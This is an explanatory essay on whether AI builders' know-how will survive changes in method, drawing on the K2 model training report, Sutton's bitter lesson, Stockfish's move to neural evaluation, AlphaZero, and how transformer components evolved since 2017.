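# Whether frontier AI builders' knowledge will carry over to successor systems

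## What builders know and what it would mean for it to carry over

Frontier builders are the researchers and engineers who design, train and test the most capable AI models. They know a lot about how current models work, and outsiders often ask for their judgment about future systems. It is unclear whether their knowledge will apply to those systems, because AI methods change and a fact about one kind of system can be false or meaningless for the next.

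When a builder describes how a system two generations ahead will behave, a reader who cannot check the claim has to decide how much weight to give it, and builders' forecasts differ. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention. A month later Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who trains open language models, wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that he expected models to become superhuman engineers of large chip clusters within a few years, but did not expect this to make them "dramatically different in nature". Both men are making claims about later models based on experience with present ones.

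How much that experience helps depends partly on how different the later models are. Next year's larger version of a current model poses a fairly mild problem. The harder case is a successor system, meaning a future AI system built with a method that differs from today's in at least one main part. One example would be a system that keeps learning after its release.

### How developers make a frontier model

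The companies with the most capable models publish little about how they build them. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with over 100 contributing experts, lists this among the main gaps in the evidence. Open projects disclose far more. In November 2026 the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their data, code and training logs, and described the work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). In the team's own tests, the largest model ranks first or second among five open models on most coding and agentic benchmarks. The paper is a good example of what builders know, but it doesn't show what the closed laboratories do.

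A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest K2 model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through 61 layers of calculation. The layers follow the transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each token draws information from other tokens through a step called attention. The model has about 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. In most layers, a small routing network picks eight of 192 blocks of parameters for each token, so the model uses only about 23 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3, a much larger open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

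In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37 per cent for the right token. The program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. The K2 Team repeated this step 450,000 times on about 34 million tokens at a time, 15.1 trillion tokens in all, and the loss averaged 0.98 over the last thousand steps. Pretraining took most of the computing power. The team then trained the model on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and increased the amount of text it can take in at once from about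 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

So far the model has learned to continue text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it on the results of its actions. The K2 Team placed the model in environments such as a search engine, a software sandbox or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored each outcome, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team made five specialised versions this way, combined their weights into one model, and closed the remaining gaps with a round of training on demonstrations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, the stage that includes RL, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

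After the developer releases the model, its weights are "frozen in time", as the AI news site Transformer put it in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). A long conversation can change a model's answers, because the conversation becomes part of its input, but it doesn't change the weights. Developers can later fine-tune the model again or connect it to a database of recent facts instead of repeating all of pretraining. Some also reuse old weights when they build the next model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started with the compatible core of its predecessor's weights and was then trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

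### Four kinds of knowledge

Making such a model takes several sorts of know-how, and a change of method would not hit them equally.

Recipe knowledge means knowing which components, settings and data mixes work in present models. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the K2 models mark each token's position by rotating some of its numbers through an angle that grows with its place in the text. A setting called the base controls how slow the slowest rotations are. The team raised it from 500,000 to 1 million and then to 10 million as the texts grew longer, to keep distant positions distinguishable. This knowledge is useful to anyone training a similar model but has almost no value for a network that marks position in another way.

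Scaling method is the ability to run small experiments and predict from them what a large run will do. The K2 Team first planned to process about 67 million tokens per step, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a similar training budget. To check the plan, the team scaled the number down for small networks of three widths and compared it with a number half as large, trying nine learning rates for each setting. Halving lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. Validation loss fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 per cent at two of the widths and rose by 0.1 per cent at the third. On this thin evidence, the team halved the figure for the large run, replacing a plan taken from another developer's recipe with one based on its own measurements.

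Large runs also break, and keeping them going takes engineering skill, meaning the ability to run training jobs on many chips, with their data pipelines, software and fault handling. The K2 Team's monitoring program checks the loss every half hour and restarts the run from a saved copy if the loss jumps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarts from the nearest copy mostly ended in the same jump, and only a return to step 196,000 got the run past it. The problem recurred later, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. The team deliberately allows such loops because repeated failure at one step alerts an engineer, who then judges how far back to go. Pretraining the largest model took 40 of these deeper rollbacks.

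Behavioural knowledge is knowledge of how current models act, generalise and fail. For instance, the K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to repeating themselves in loops. They treated this with a short extra stage of training on preference pairs drawn from the models' own looping outputs.

Forecasting how a future system will behave depends mostly on behavioural knowledge, but a forecaster's reputation may rest on having designed or run large models. A person can have that experience without having much behavioural knowledge. Such knowledge is also uncertain for existing systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, and tests before release as an unreliable guide to performance in real use.

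### Three outcomes when the method changes

Whether knowledge "carries over" is too vague a question to settle with evidence. It is easier to answer for a specific belief, by looking at what happened to it when the method changed and asking separately how builders had arrived at it. Three outcomes are possible.

The specific belief may still hold. The K2 Team found in small experiments that the best learning rate falls with the inverse square root of the number of parameters at work on each token:

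η ∝ N^(−1/2)

Here η is the learning rate and N is the number of parameters, so a model four times as large should be trained at half the learning rate. The team had extrapolated in the same way for its previous model, K2-V2. The small experiments behind the rule used dense networks, which use every parameter for every token, but the team applied the rule up to its largest model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. The team used the rule to help choose its learning rates, and training succeeded, so the rule was good enough, though it may not have given the best rate.

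The belief may also fail while the way of finding such things out still works. Sudden jumps in the loss, known as spikes, came overwhelmingly in the first 40 per cent of training for K2-V2. The team detects spikes with a score:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The loss at a given step is y, the median of recent losses is m, and MAD is the median distance of recent losses from m. A spike begins when z exceeds 5. When the team applied this detector to the new model closest in design to K2-V2, only 52 per cent of spikes fell in the first 40 per cent of the run. The team suspects this is because it held the learning rate at its peak, whereas it had lowered the rate gradually for K2-V2. The one new model with a gradually falling rate had 91 per cent of its spikes early, which fits the explanation, although that model was also much smaller and trained on less data. The general belief that spikes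 come early lasted only one generation, but the detector was still useful on the next, where the team used it to find that the belief was wrong.

In the remaining outcome, neither the belief nor the method survives. According to Transformer, AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a diagnostic program as hundreds of if-then rules. Today's language models learn patterns from data during training, so their builders need neither those rules nor the skill of getting them from doctors. Rich Sutton drew on similar cases for his "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human domain knowledge.

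Beliefs that still hold for a successor system can support a forecast today, but methods can't be used to make one until somebody has a version of the new system to try them on. A builder whose methods carry over may therefore be an excellent person to ask after the first small experiments on a successor, and a much weaker guide before them.

### The case for lasting knowledge and the case for obsolescence

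The record gives some reason to expect builders' knowledge to last. The transformer dates from 2017, and the K2 Team still used it in 2026, even taking the depth, width and attention settings for three models from an earlier family, Qwen3. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that the current paradigm will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. It argues that more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until 2030, and that this growth should keep producing gains. It adds that rival approaches start far behind in expertise and capital, attract less investment while the current approach keeps working, and have not yet shown comparable promise. Much might carry over even to a new method. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't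 Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that laboratories would quickly give any promising replacement the computing power they already have, and that scaling would continue from wherever language models had stopped. But the paradigm, as DeepMind defines it, could last while much of the builders' knowledge did not. The definition covers the scaling of computation and data, learning and search, and algorithmic innovation in general, so a network without attention could fall within it and still make much recipe knowledge useless.

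The case for obsolescence starts with changes to the method that are under way or that builders expect. As RL takes a larger share of training, facts about models that mainly predict text may apply less well to models shaped by trial and error. Continual learning would let a model's weights keep changing after release, so later use could alter the system that was tested. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning in January 2026 among the "one or two more big breakthroughs" that may still be needed for human-level AI, in an interview quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has bet that somebody will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier networks, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. If AI systems come to do the designing,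 human builders may not know the recipe at all. An early change is also possible despite the transformer's long run. Alexander applies a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law, which gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. After nine years of transformers, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance within three years. It uses no information specific to AI, and Alexander offers it as a rough bound. But researchers at Google DeepMind also write, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), that the limits of the current paradigm "are not fully understood", and according to the company's own safety plan, many of its proposals would no longer be appropriate after a paradigm shift.

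## Chess engines and the bitter lesson: which expertise survived

Chess programs are more informative than the diagnostic program of the 1970s because their developers replaced one large part, kept others and measured the effect of each change. Chess is also the first example in the essay that named the bitter lesson.

### Sutton's argument

Computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) builds its argument on that trend. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, observes that most AI researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which is nearly true over the length of one project. The quickest way to get a better result is then to build in what people know about the task, which helps at first and satisfies the researchers. Over a longer period, progress from built-in knowledge levels off while computing power keeps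 growing. Other researchers eventually do better with methods that can use the extra power, through search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

In principle, a team could both build in human knowledge and use general methods that scale with computation. Sutton thinks this rarely works in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go about twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

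Sutton discredits knowledge of the task that people write into a program by hand to reduce the need for search or learning. He wants researchers to build in knowledge of how to search and learn. "You need fancy algorithms", he said in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, so long as they scale with computation. The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge is a little blurred. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. People chose that assumption about images by hand, but it makes learning from many images more efficient rather than replacing it.

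The essay generalises from a few fields that Sutton picked himself. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called his conclusion an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

### How a network replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in the open. It chooses moves with a search and an evaluation. The search works through possible moves, replies and counter-replies to some depth, and the evaluation scores each position where the search stops. The search then passes these scores back up the tree of moves, assuming that each side picks its best option. A technique called alpha-beta lets it skip most of the tree. Suppose one move guarantees White a score of 0.5, and the search finds that a second move allows a reply that leaves White with −1. The search can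 skip Black's other replies to the second move, because White won't play it.

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula built from chess concepts that experts had chosen and developers had tuned. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the alternative that the developers added on 6 August 2020. NNUE is a small neural network that computes the evaluation from basic inputs, such as which piece stands on which square. Its trainers used the evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to moderate depth, so the network learned to estimate a search's result without running one. At that time, Stockfish's own searches still used the hand-written formula to evaluate their final positions. If the training evaluations came from those searches, the network initially learned from that formula.

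Both evaluations could feed the same search on the same hardware, so a match between them isolated the effect of the evaluation. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63 per cent of the points, or a lead of 93 Elo. A second test of 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, gave 89.

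For the next three years the engine used both evaluations. The network was slower than the formula, so a change made the day the network was added limited it to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material and left the rest to the formula (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020). Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020 and was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). That figure covers every change between the two releases.

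The developers stopped improving the formula but kept it in the engine, thinking it might lead to new inputs for the network or new ideas for the search. This "did not materialize", they wrote in a note that appears in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. By then the formula took up about a quarter of the code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo, and the developers accepted the loss so they would no longer have to maintain the formula. The timestamp in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) dates the removal to 11 July 2023. According to the project's wiki, as a forum user quotes it in *SF wiki exploration*, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo behind the network.

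Stockfish 16.1, released in early 2024, was the first version without the formula. A second, smaller network replaced it in evaluating easily decided positions, the only ones for which it was still used. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 27 Elo from all the release's changes combined.

This history supports Sutton's claim that learning wins in the end, but it doesn't show the plateau he describes. The formula stopped improving because its developers stopped working on it once they had something better. The network also played well on ordinary processors, and its extra computation had gone into training beforehand.

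Chess knowledge later returned as extra inputs to the engine's network. In Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the developers added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. People chose these inputs, and training determined their weights. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 46 Elo for the release, which also included a better search, so the contribution of the threat inputs alone is unclear. For Stockfish 19, which gained up to 44 more, the team removed some threat inputs as redundant. A much larger network could probably learn to detect threats without these inputs, but Stockfish's network has to stay small because the engine searches more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. When computation is this limited, hand-chosen knowledge can still help, which is consistent with Sutton's account of why it helps in the short term.

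### What the developers kept

The network feeds the same kind of alpha-beta search as the formula did, and years of work on that search kept their value. The search's settings lasted less well. Early futility pruning skips moves that look too far behind to matter. In January 2020 a developer measured its benefit at 50 Elo, up from 30 in an older test, although only the thresholds in its code had changed. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), the developer attributes the rise to changes elsewhere in the search. So even before the network arrived, the value of futility pruning depended on the version of the engine.

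Skill at writing fast code became more useful after the change. The first layer of an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") keeps a running total of lists of weights, one for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one, which takes much less computation than starting again. Without such optimizations, the search would lose more from the network's slowness than it gained from its accuracy.

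The developers also kept Fishtest, their public testing system. When a developer submits a change, volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one, as Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains. By Stockfish 16, the team could use tens of thousands of processor cores. It needs them because most changes add very little playing strength, and measuring a difference of a few Elo typically takes tens of thousands of games, according to the Stockfish FAQ.

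Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential test, set out in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, and keeps updating a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [ P(results | gain of b) / P(results | gain of a) ]

Here a and b are two possible values for the gain from the change, with b the larger, and other unknown quantities take the values that best fit the results. The test usually stops when the log-likelihood ratio rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, which means the results are about 19 times as probable under one value as under the other.

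In November 2025, for example, a developer named Daniel Monroe retuned the search settings to suit the network's new threat inputs. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) reports that the new settings failed after 108,320 fast games, in a test comparing gains of 0 and 2 points, but passed after 43,272 slower games, in a test comparing 0.5 and 2.5. Engine developers use fast games as a stand-in for slow ones, much as the K2 Team used small networks to choose settings for large ones. If they had relied on fast games alone, they would have rejected a useful change.

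Fishtest could judge neural networks because it compares only the results of games. Its maintainers had to adapt the system in 2020, but it used the same comparison whether a patch changed a hand-written term or replaced the whole evaluation. This makes it the closest thing in chess to the scaling method of frontier builders, with the advantage that everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But the developers could not use it to learn about neural evaluation until somebody had built a network to test, and the idea for that came from outside the project, from programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess. The developers then measured the network's value precisely, but the old code never provided the new ideas they thought it might.

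Some chess enthusiasts thought the removal was a mistake. One argued in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched human thinking and could be switched on or off by the user, while the network is a black box. The hand-written knowledge was still valuable to players who wanted an explanation, even though it no longer helped the engine win games, which is what Fishtest measures.

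### AlphaZero

Researchers at DeepMind removed chess knowledge more thoroughly. David Silver and colleagues, who published their results in *Science* in 2018, gave AlphaZero the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. It had no human games to learn from, no opening book and no hand-written evaluation, and it trained by playing against itself. For each position, the network produced a probability p for every legal move and a prediction v of the final result. A tree search used both to explore promising lines and arrived at better move probabilities, π. After the game ended with result z, the training program adjusted the weights to reduce

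(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is large when the network mispredicts the result, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. A better network improved the search, and the improved search then supplied better targets for the network.

The chess version trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Because the two programs also differed in search and hardware, the match is weaker evidence about the evaluation alone than the Stockfish team's test of August 2020.

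AlphaZero is better evidence about its builders' knowledge of learning methods. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, so that knowledge carried over between games, though expertise in openings would not have. Some of that knowledge was also old. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Gerald Tesauro trained by reinforcement learning in the 1990s. AlphaGo added a new way of searching and far more computation.

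Alpha-beta, the older search method, remained useful after AlphaZero's success. Stockfish's developers kept it and now train their networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. The Stockfish team says its engine still dominates computer tournaments.

### Whether the lesson favours today's builders

Sutton's bitter lesson favours a wide class of methods that includes alpha-beta search, AlphaZero's self-play and the pretraining of transformers. Someone who has mastered one of these may know little about another, so the lesson doesn't vindicate the particular expertise of people who scale language models, even though they use enormous amounts of computation. Stockfish's developers were already experts in search, a general method, when the learned evaluation arrived from outside. The lesson could hold for every future AI system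 even if the builders of present ones lost much of their advantage.

Much of what builders know may count as domain knowledge, like knowing how much a passed pawn is worth in chess. Scaling know-how is different because it concerns how to make a general method improve as computation grows. It includes both the scaling method and much of engineering skill. Recipe knowledge is harder to classify. The K2 Team's choice of a base for its position rotations concerns transformers, rather than the model's tasks or learning in general, so one can reasonably call it domain knowledge with the transformer as the domain.

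Sutton seems open to extending the lesson in this direction. He agreed with Patel's suggestion that, according to the lesson, hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation. He also said that when a neural network generalises well, it is because researchers tried things until they found a version that did. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the training problems, but in his view nothing in it favours solutions that generalise. If he is right, builders are still supplying by hand something that a better algorithm might one day find. Patel objected that models had progressed from simple arithmetic to olympiad problems, which looks like widening generalisation. Sutton answered that nobody knows what the models had already seen in training, and that some problems may have only one solution.

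A training trick may differ from a chess formula, however, because its benefit may not shrink as models grow. Suppose that computing power doubles every 18 months, the rule of thumb Sutton used in the Sequoia Capital interview. A trick that halves the computation a model needs is then worth 18 months of waiting for better hardware. If it still halves the computation for models a thousand times larger, its value never levels off, and it becomes worthless only when builders change to a design it doesn't fit. If its benefit shrinks with scale, the trick is much more like the hand-written knowledge in Sutton's examples. Builders can tell which kind of trick they have by measuring its benefit at several scales.

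### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Sutton doubts that the bitter lesson favors language models. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform better and scale further. If he is right, language models would be another approach that did well by using human knowledge and was then overtaken. In 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because training on the internet allowed enormous scaling but the internet is finite. By then he had a commercial interest in the question, having co-founded a company to build agents that learn from experience.

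Patel gave the usual reply that pretraining is itself a general method, and the only scalable way anyone has found to turn vast amounts of computation into knowledge of the world. He added that most people who hold this view also expect future computation to go mainly into learning from experience. They want to start from a language model because it gets some answers right from the beginning, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that it always has been in practice. He speculated that this is because people become locked into that approach.

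Part of this disagreement is about what "human knowledge" means. In 2019 Sutton mostly criticized what researchers had written into programs. He praised deep learning in speech recognition for relying less on human knowledge while "learning on huge training sets", which largely consisted of human speech that people had transcribed. By that standard, learning from human text counts as a general method. His later objection about where the data comes from and when it will run out is a different argument and needs separate evidence.

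The evidence from chess and Go is mixed on whether human knowledge is a bad place to start. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and AlphaZero surpassed it without them. But Stockfish kept getting stronger as its developers moved from a hand-written evaluation formula to a hybrid and then to networks trained on data from a self-taught engine, and they never had to discard their search or start again. Replacing an evaluation is easy, though, when the rest of the engine needs only a single number from it. A language model has no such clean division between what it learned from text and what it might later learn from experience.

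Developers might also get around the limits of human text by generating synthetic data. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital raised this in an interview, Sutton called it "a big mistake", because any program that generates data describes a world far simpler than the real one. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Huang pointed to self-driving companies that had trained mainly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that engineers had repeatedly corrected those simulators by hand. The dispute depends on whether such corrections are too expensive to scale, which his reply leaves open.

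If Patel's side is right, builders will keep using much of what they know about pretraining, including how to choose and prepare data. They would keep less of that knowledge under Sutton's programme. He wants every weight in a network to have its own step size, which the system learns during training. Javed doubts that builders could add such algorithms to an existing language model, and expects they would have to train a new one from scratch. The K2 Team's rule for setting the learning rate from the number of parameters might then be of little use, although builders would still need small experiments to check how well the system was learning its step sizes.

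## The transformer since 2017: what stayed and what was replaced

Sutton's alternative to language models is still mostly a proposal, so nobody can yet check how much of today's know-how would carry over to it. The transformer, by contrast, has a nine-year record, during which builders have replaced most of its parts but kept the name.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The leading translation systems were then recurrent networks, which process tokens one after another, so a chip can't work on all the tokens of a training sentence at once. The transformer drops recurrence and connects every token directly to every other. The larger of the 2017 models trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the earlier systems on a standard English-to-German test.

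### The attention formula

An attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. The query works rather like a search term, the keys like labels on a set of files, and the values like the files' contents. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked in the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

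Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for a pair of tokens, calculated as the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The layer divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. For each token, the softmax turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a token has only two scaled scores, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

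Dividing the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each key, keeps them in a range where the network can learn. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With keys of 64 numbers, scores before division are typically around 8 in size. Without the division, scores of 2 and 0 would be 16 and 0, and the first token would get practically all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients become extremely small in that situation, which means training can barely adjust the network.

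Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

### The parts compared

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is a useful midpoint. For 2026, two open models have detailed public reports. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 552 billion parameters in its main network. The unpublished designs of the leading closed laboratories may differ from these.

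| Part | Original (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) | Mellum 2 (2026) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder and decoder, 6 layers each | Decoder only, 96 layers | Decoder only, 28 layers | One stack of 40 layers; the lower half is a "causal encoder" |
| Normalisation | After each block | Before each block | Before each block | Before each block |
| Token positions | Fixed waves added to the input | Learned numbers added to the input | Rotated queries and keys | Partly rotated queries and keys |
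| Feed-forward part | One network, ReLU | One network, GELU | 64 gated experts, 8 per token | 384 gated experts, 6 per token, plus 1 for every token |
| Keys and values | Separate for each of 8 heads | Separate for each of 96 heads | 32 query heads share 4 sets | 64 query heads share one compressed entry, reused across layers |
| Reach of attention | Whole sentence | All earlier tokens or a nearby band, in alternate layers | Last 1,024 tokens in three layers out of four | Nearest 128 tokens plus 512 selected entries in most layers |
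| Path between blocks | Single | Single | Single | Four parallel streams |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | Muon | Muon for most matrices |
| Longest input | Sentences | 2,048 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1 million tokens |

The task changed with the move to a single decoder. In translation, the encoder reads the whole source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output and to its own earlier tokens. A language model treats question and answer as one text, so it needs only the decoder. A mask sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it zero attention weight. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting thousands of labelled examples for each new task, so they put the instruction and typically 10 to 100 examples into GPT-3's input, without changing the model's weights.

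DeepSeek has since reused the word "encoder" with a different meaning, for the lower 20 layers of a model. These layers use the same mask as a decoder, and their output supplies most of the keys and values for the upper 20. The model can therefore process nearly all of a prompt with its lower half, using 8 billion parameters per token instead of the 16 billion it uses to generate text.

Moving the normalisation made deep networks easier to train. Each block adds its result to its input, an arrangement known as a residual connection, and normalisation rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. If F is the block, the two versions are

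2017: x ← Norm(x + F(x))
later: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

In the 2017 version, each layer rescales the running total, so the training signal has to pass through every normalisation to reach the lowest layers. The later version gives the signal a path of plain additions. Some builders have since changed the design further. The models in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which Google describes as having "the same general decoder-only transformer architecture" as their predecessors, normalise both before and after each block. DeepSeek widened the path to four streams that the network mixes between blocks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an earlier form of this design often became unstable when researchers stacked many layers. DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1, so that mixing can't amplify the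 signal.

Rotary position encoding, which the K2 models also use, makes the attention score depend on the distance between tokens. A layer rotates a pair of numbers in the query at position m by an angle mθ and the matching pair in the key at position n by nθ, so their dot product depends on the positions only through m − n. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each position, up to a limit of 2,048. Rotation has no such limit, although models still need adjustment to handle texts longer than those they trained on. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Poolside extended its smaller model's context window from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens by doubling one rotation setting, with no further training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a model with no position encoding.

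The feed-forward part of 2017 multiplied by one matrix, set negative results to zero and multiplied by a second matrix. The gated version adds a third matrix:

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃) W₂

SiLU is a smooth version of the old cut-off at zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so one list controls how much of the other gets through. Builders adopted gating because models that used it scored better in tests, though there was no agreed theory of why. Noam Shazeer proposed this replacement in 2020, having earlier proposed the scaled dot product for the 2017 paper.

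### Mixture of experts

A larger feed-forward network can store more, but in a conventional layer every token pays for all of it. A mixture of experts, which the largest K2 model uses in most layers, splits the network into many smaller ones, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The layer then adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Each expert in Mellum 2 has three matrices of 2,304 by 896 numbers, or about 6.2 million parameters. The 64 experts in each of 28 layers total 11.1 billion parameters, nearly the whole model, but each token uses only 1.4 billion of them. Including attention and the vocabulary, Mellum 2 uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token.

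Routing creates a balancing problem that the 2017 design didn't have. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others get little training and the chips that hold them sit idle. Poolside adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. DeepSeek mainly adjusts a correction for each expert after every training step, and keeps separate corrections for text and images because the two kinds of token tend to go to different experts. DeepSeek and Poolside also include a shared expert that every token uses, but JetBrains doesn't. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that other large models mostly use fine-grained experts and top-k routing too, but differ in their use of shared experts, their balancing methods and how they spread experts over chips.

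In 2017, the transformer introduced by Vaswani and colleagues outperformed earlier translation systems, including a recurrent network with a mixture of experts. Builders dropped recurrence but later added mixtures of experts to the transformer, so some knowledge from the older design remained useful.

### Grouped-query and latent attention

A decoder writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones. Programs store them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. In bytes per token, the cache takes

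2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 covers a key and a value. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads of size 128 and 2 bytes a number needs 524,288 bytes, or 0.5 MB, for every token. At 131,072 tokens, one conversation takes up 64 GiB. Grouped-query attention keeps all 32 query heads but lets each group share one set of keys and values. With 8 sets in place of 32, the cache shrinks to a quarter, or 16 GiB.

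GPT-3 would need 4.5 MB per token by the same formula. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) points out that GPT-3's banded layers still produce keys and values for every token, so they don't reduce this figure. The 2020 design was workable because its inputs were limited to 2,048 tokens, at which a full cache takes 9 GiB. At 131,072 tokens, the cache would take 576 GiB.

JetBrains tested different numbers of key-value heads and chose 4. With 8, the model was much slower at serving many users at once, and with 2, quality was too low. For a single user the number hardly mattered, because the cache was mostly empty. The best number therefore depends on the model's expected use as well as on the network.

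Latent attention goes further and stores one short list per token, from which each head computes its own keys and values through learned matrices. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University compared a list of 576 numbers with the 2,048 that grouped-query attention needed for 8 heads. The shorter list initially gave worse results, scoring 33.5 on the programming test HumanEval against 38.5 for grouped-query attention. The team traced the gap to Muon, an optimiser that evens out each matrix of weight changes so that no direction dominates. When they applied Muon to each head separately instead of to the whole matrix, the score rose to 36.7. The team considers the two designs equal after this change, though latent attention still trailed on several tests. JetBrains also considered latent attention but decided the gain didn't justify the trouble at its model's size.

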